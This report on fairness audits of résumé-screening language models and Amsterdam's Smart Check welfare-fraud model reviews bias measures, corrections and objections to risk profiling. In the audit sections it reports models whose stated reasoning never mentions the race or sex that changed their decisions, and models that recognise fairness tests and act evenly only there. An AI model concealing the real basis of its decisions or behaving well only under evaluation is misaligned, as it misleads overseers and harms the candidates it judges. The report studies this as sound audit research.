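Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses when a program selects many people or a model predicts much worse for one group. The correction also uses group membership openly. Supporters of anticlassification reject this, and Title VII forbids employers from setting cut-offs by race or sex.

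### Language models that read résumés

Employers can now ask a language model whether to interview someone. Researchers audit these models as they audit human recruiters, by submitting the same application under different names. In a US field experiment that tested human recruiters with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

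In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favored white-sounding names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no clear racial gap or favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. Most also favored women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then improved. The figures fit this explanation, but only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024.

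Those prompts were short. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found in a similarly simple test that telling a model not to discriminate removed nearly all the bias. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, and sometimes an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same warnings against bias, gaps in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

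Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's company description caused the gaps, but the gaps remained after they deleted it. Asking models to reason before answering removed the gap in one setting, but the top-10% instruction brought it back. The models' stated reasons never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, so reading them would not have revealed the bias. The researchers found it by resubmitting applications with one detail changed, the kind of check that Kleinberg and colleagues had recommended for investigators.

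Their correction works inside the model. A language model represents text as lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They did the same for sex. For any list v, the correction is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

where v · u is the position of v along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about one group average 4 and texts about the other average 2, the correction moves every text to 3 and leaves the rest of its content alone.

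This usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was a college such as Morehouse, which has mostly Black students, even though the researchers had found the direction using different texts. The models lost 0.1 to 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. But the method needs access to a model's internal numbers, so the researchers could try it only on open models. Their scenarios also left out detailed job descriptions and compared only two races and two sexes.

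In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models. They sent the models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, varying only the names. The models gave ratings, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no reliable difference between groups in any of the 36 planned comparisons. Being first on the list raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any difference between groups.

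This is encouraging, but the test could have missed small gaps. The prompts were also minimal and lacked the company details that had made the bias return in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. The models also often recognized the test. When they saw one profile under four names, they always ranked the four equally, and when asked the purpose of such a request, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They ranked candidates equally even when only a hobby differed, so a tie in an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model treats race. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of candidates with different qualifications, which the models rarely identified as tests.

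Other recent results depend on what the model has to produce. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found little or no bias when they changed the names on résumés, including Indian surnames associated with legally protected castes. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries, and all five gave men average figures about 1% to 3% higher than women with the same work history, education and skills. Part of the gap came from wording the researchers had added to make the résumés realistic, such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men. An employer who tested only interview decisions could miss a bias in pay.

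Most of these audits apply a version of Žliobaitė's twin test. A model can pass it and still choose fewer people from a group whose members have fewer of the credentials it selects for. An audit of a model alone also can't settle a case like *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns finished products with their own settings.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When people apply for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with errors.

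It had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to create risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam gave its code and test results to three news organizations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, explains their analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project. The model used 15 facts, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses. It left out sex, nationality, age and postcode, and the city chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag,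 a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

The city also had to choose a measure of fairness. It decided to equalize the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would not burden one group more than another. Lighthouse Reports published these shares for the model's first version.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
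| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The pattern resembles the COMPAS dispute and has the same explanation. These figures imply that the city had labeled about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants as worth investigating. Those labels may have been unfair, since they came from past investigations and the city admitted they were open to subjective interpretation.

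The city's measure can miss a disparity when base rates differ. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one, because such applicants make up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city tested its caseworkers too, and they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

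To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases with real problems counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if it was Western. They did the reverse for cases without problems. This almost eliminated the nationality gap on the city's measure in the test data. But the difference in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

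In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, with about the same success in finding real problems. Accounts disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications separately. Lighthouse Reports says they did not, in which case the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results.

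Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have fixed that problem. The reversal between groups is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. Chance is a weaker explanation if the model wrongly flagged many more people than that.

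The project's manager wanted to keep testing for about another year. But the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate, and in November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

Obermeyer and colleagues knew why the health-care program underrated Black patients, so they could change the target that caused the problem. Amsterdam, by contrast, adjusted its model to even out one set of results without establishing why it had flagged migrants more often. The success of the other corrections is still provisional, because researchers tested them on past records or fictional job applicants, and Amsterdam's correction had also looked successful before the pilot.

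### Whether to sort at all

Some of the people Smart Check was supposed to help had opposed it from the start. The Participation Council, an advisory group that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and several other features. In March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It also called the algorithm "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

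At that rate, 30 of every 1,000 applicants commit fraud. A model that caught all 30 and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others would still flag nearly 50 honest people. The city could reply that it was also looking for innocent mistakes, which can leave people in debt when they have to repay benefits. It had hoped to spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection.

Amnesty International, in *Automating Suspicion* (2026), argues that risk profiling harms other rights besides equal treatment, including privacy, social security and the presumption of innocence. Equal error rates would not answer that objection. By contrast, in its *Bestuurlijke reactie* (2026), the NPD, a network of Dutch public service bodies, calls automated risk selection essential to its members' work but accepts that it requires care.

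After stopping Smart Check, the city went back to having caseworkers sort applicants, though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told reporters that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Until 2007 the city had visited every applicant at home, which treated everyone alike but put every honest applicant through a visit. Choosing homes at random would give each honest applicant the same, much smaller chance of a visit, though investigators would find fewer problems per visit than with a good model.

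Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed the project, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. That model would also make mistakes, and it might miss eligible people in one group more often than in another. But people it wrongly selected would get an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of a visit from an investigator.
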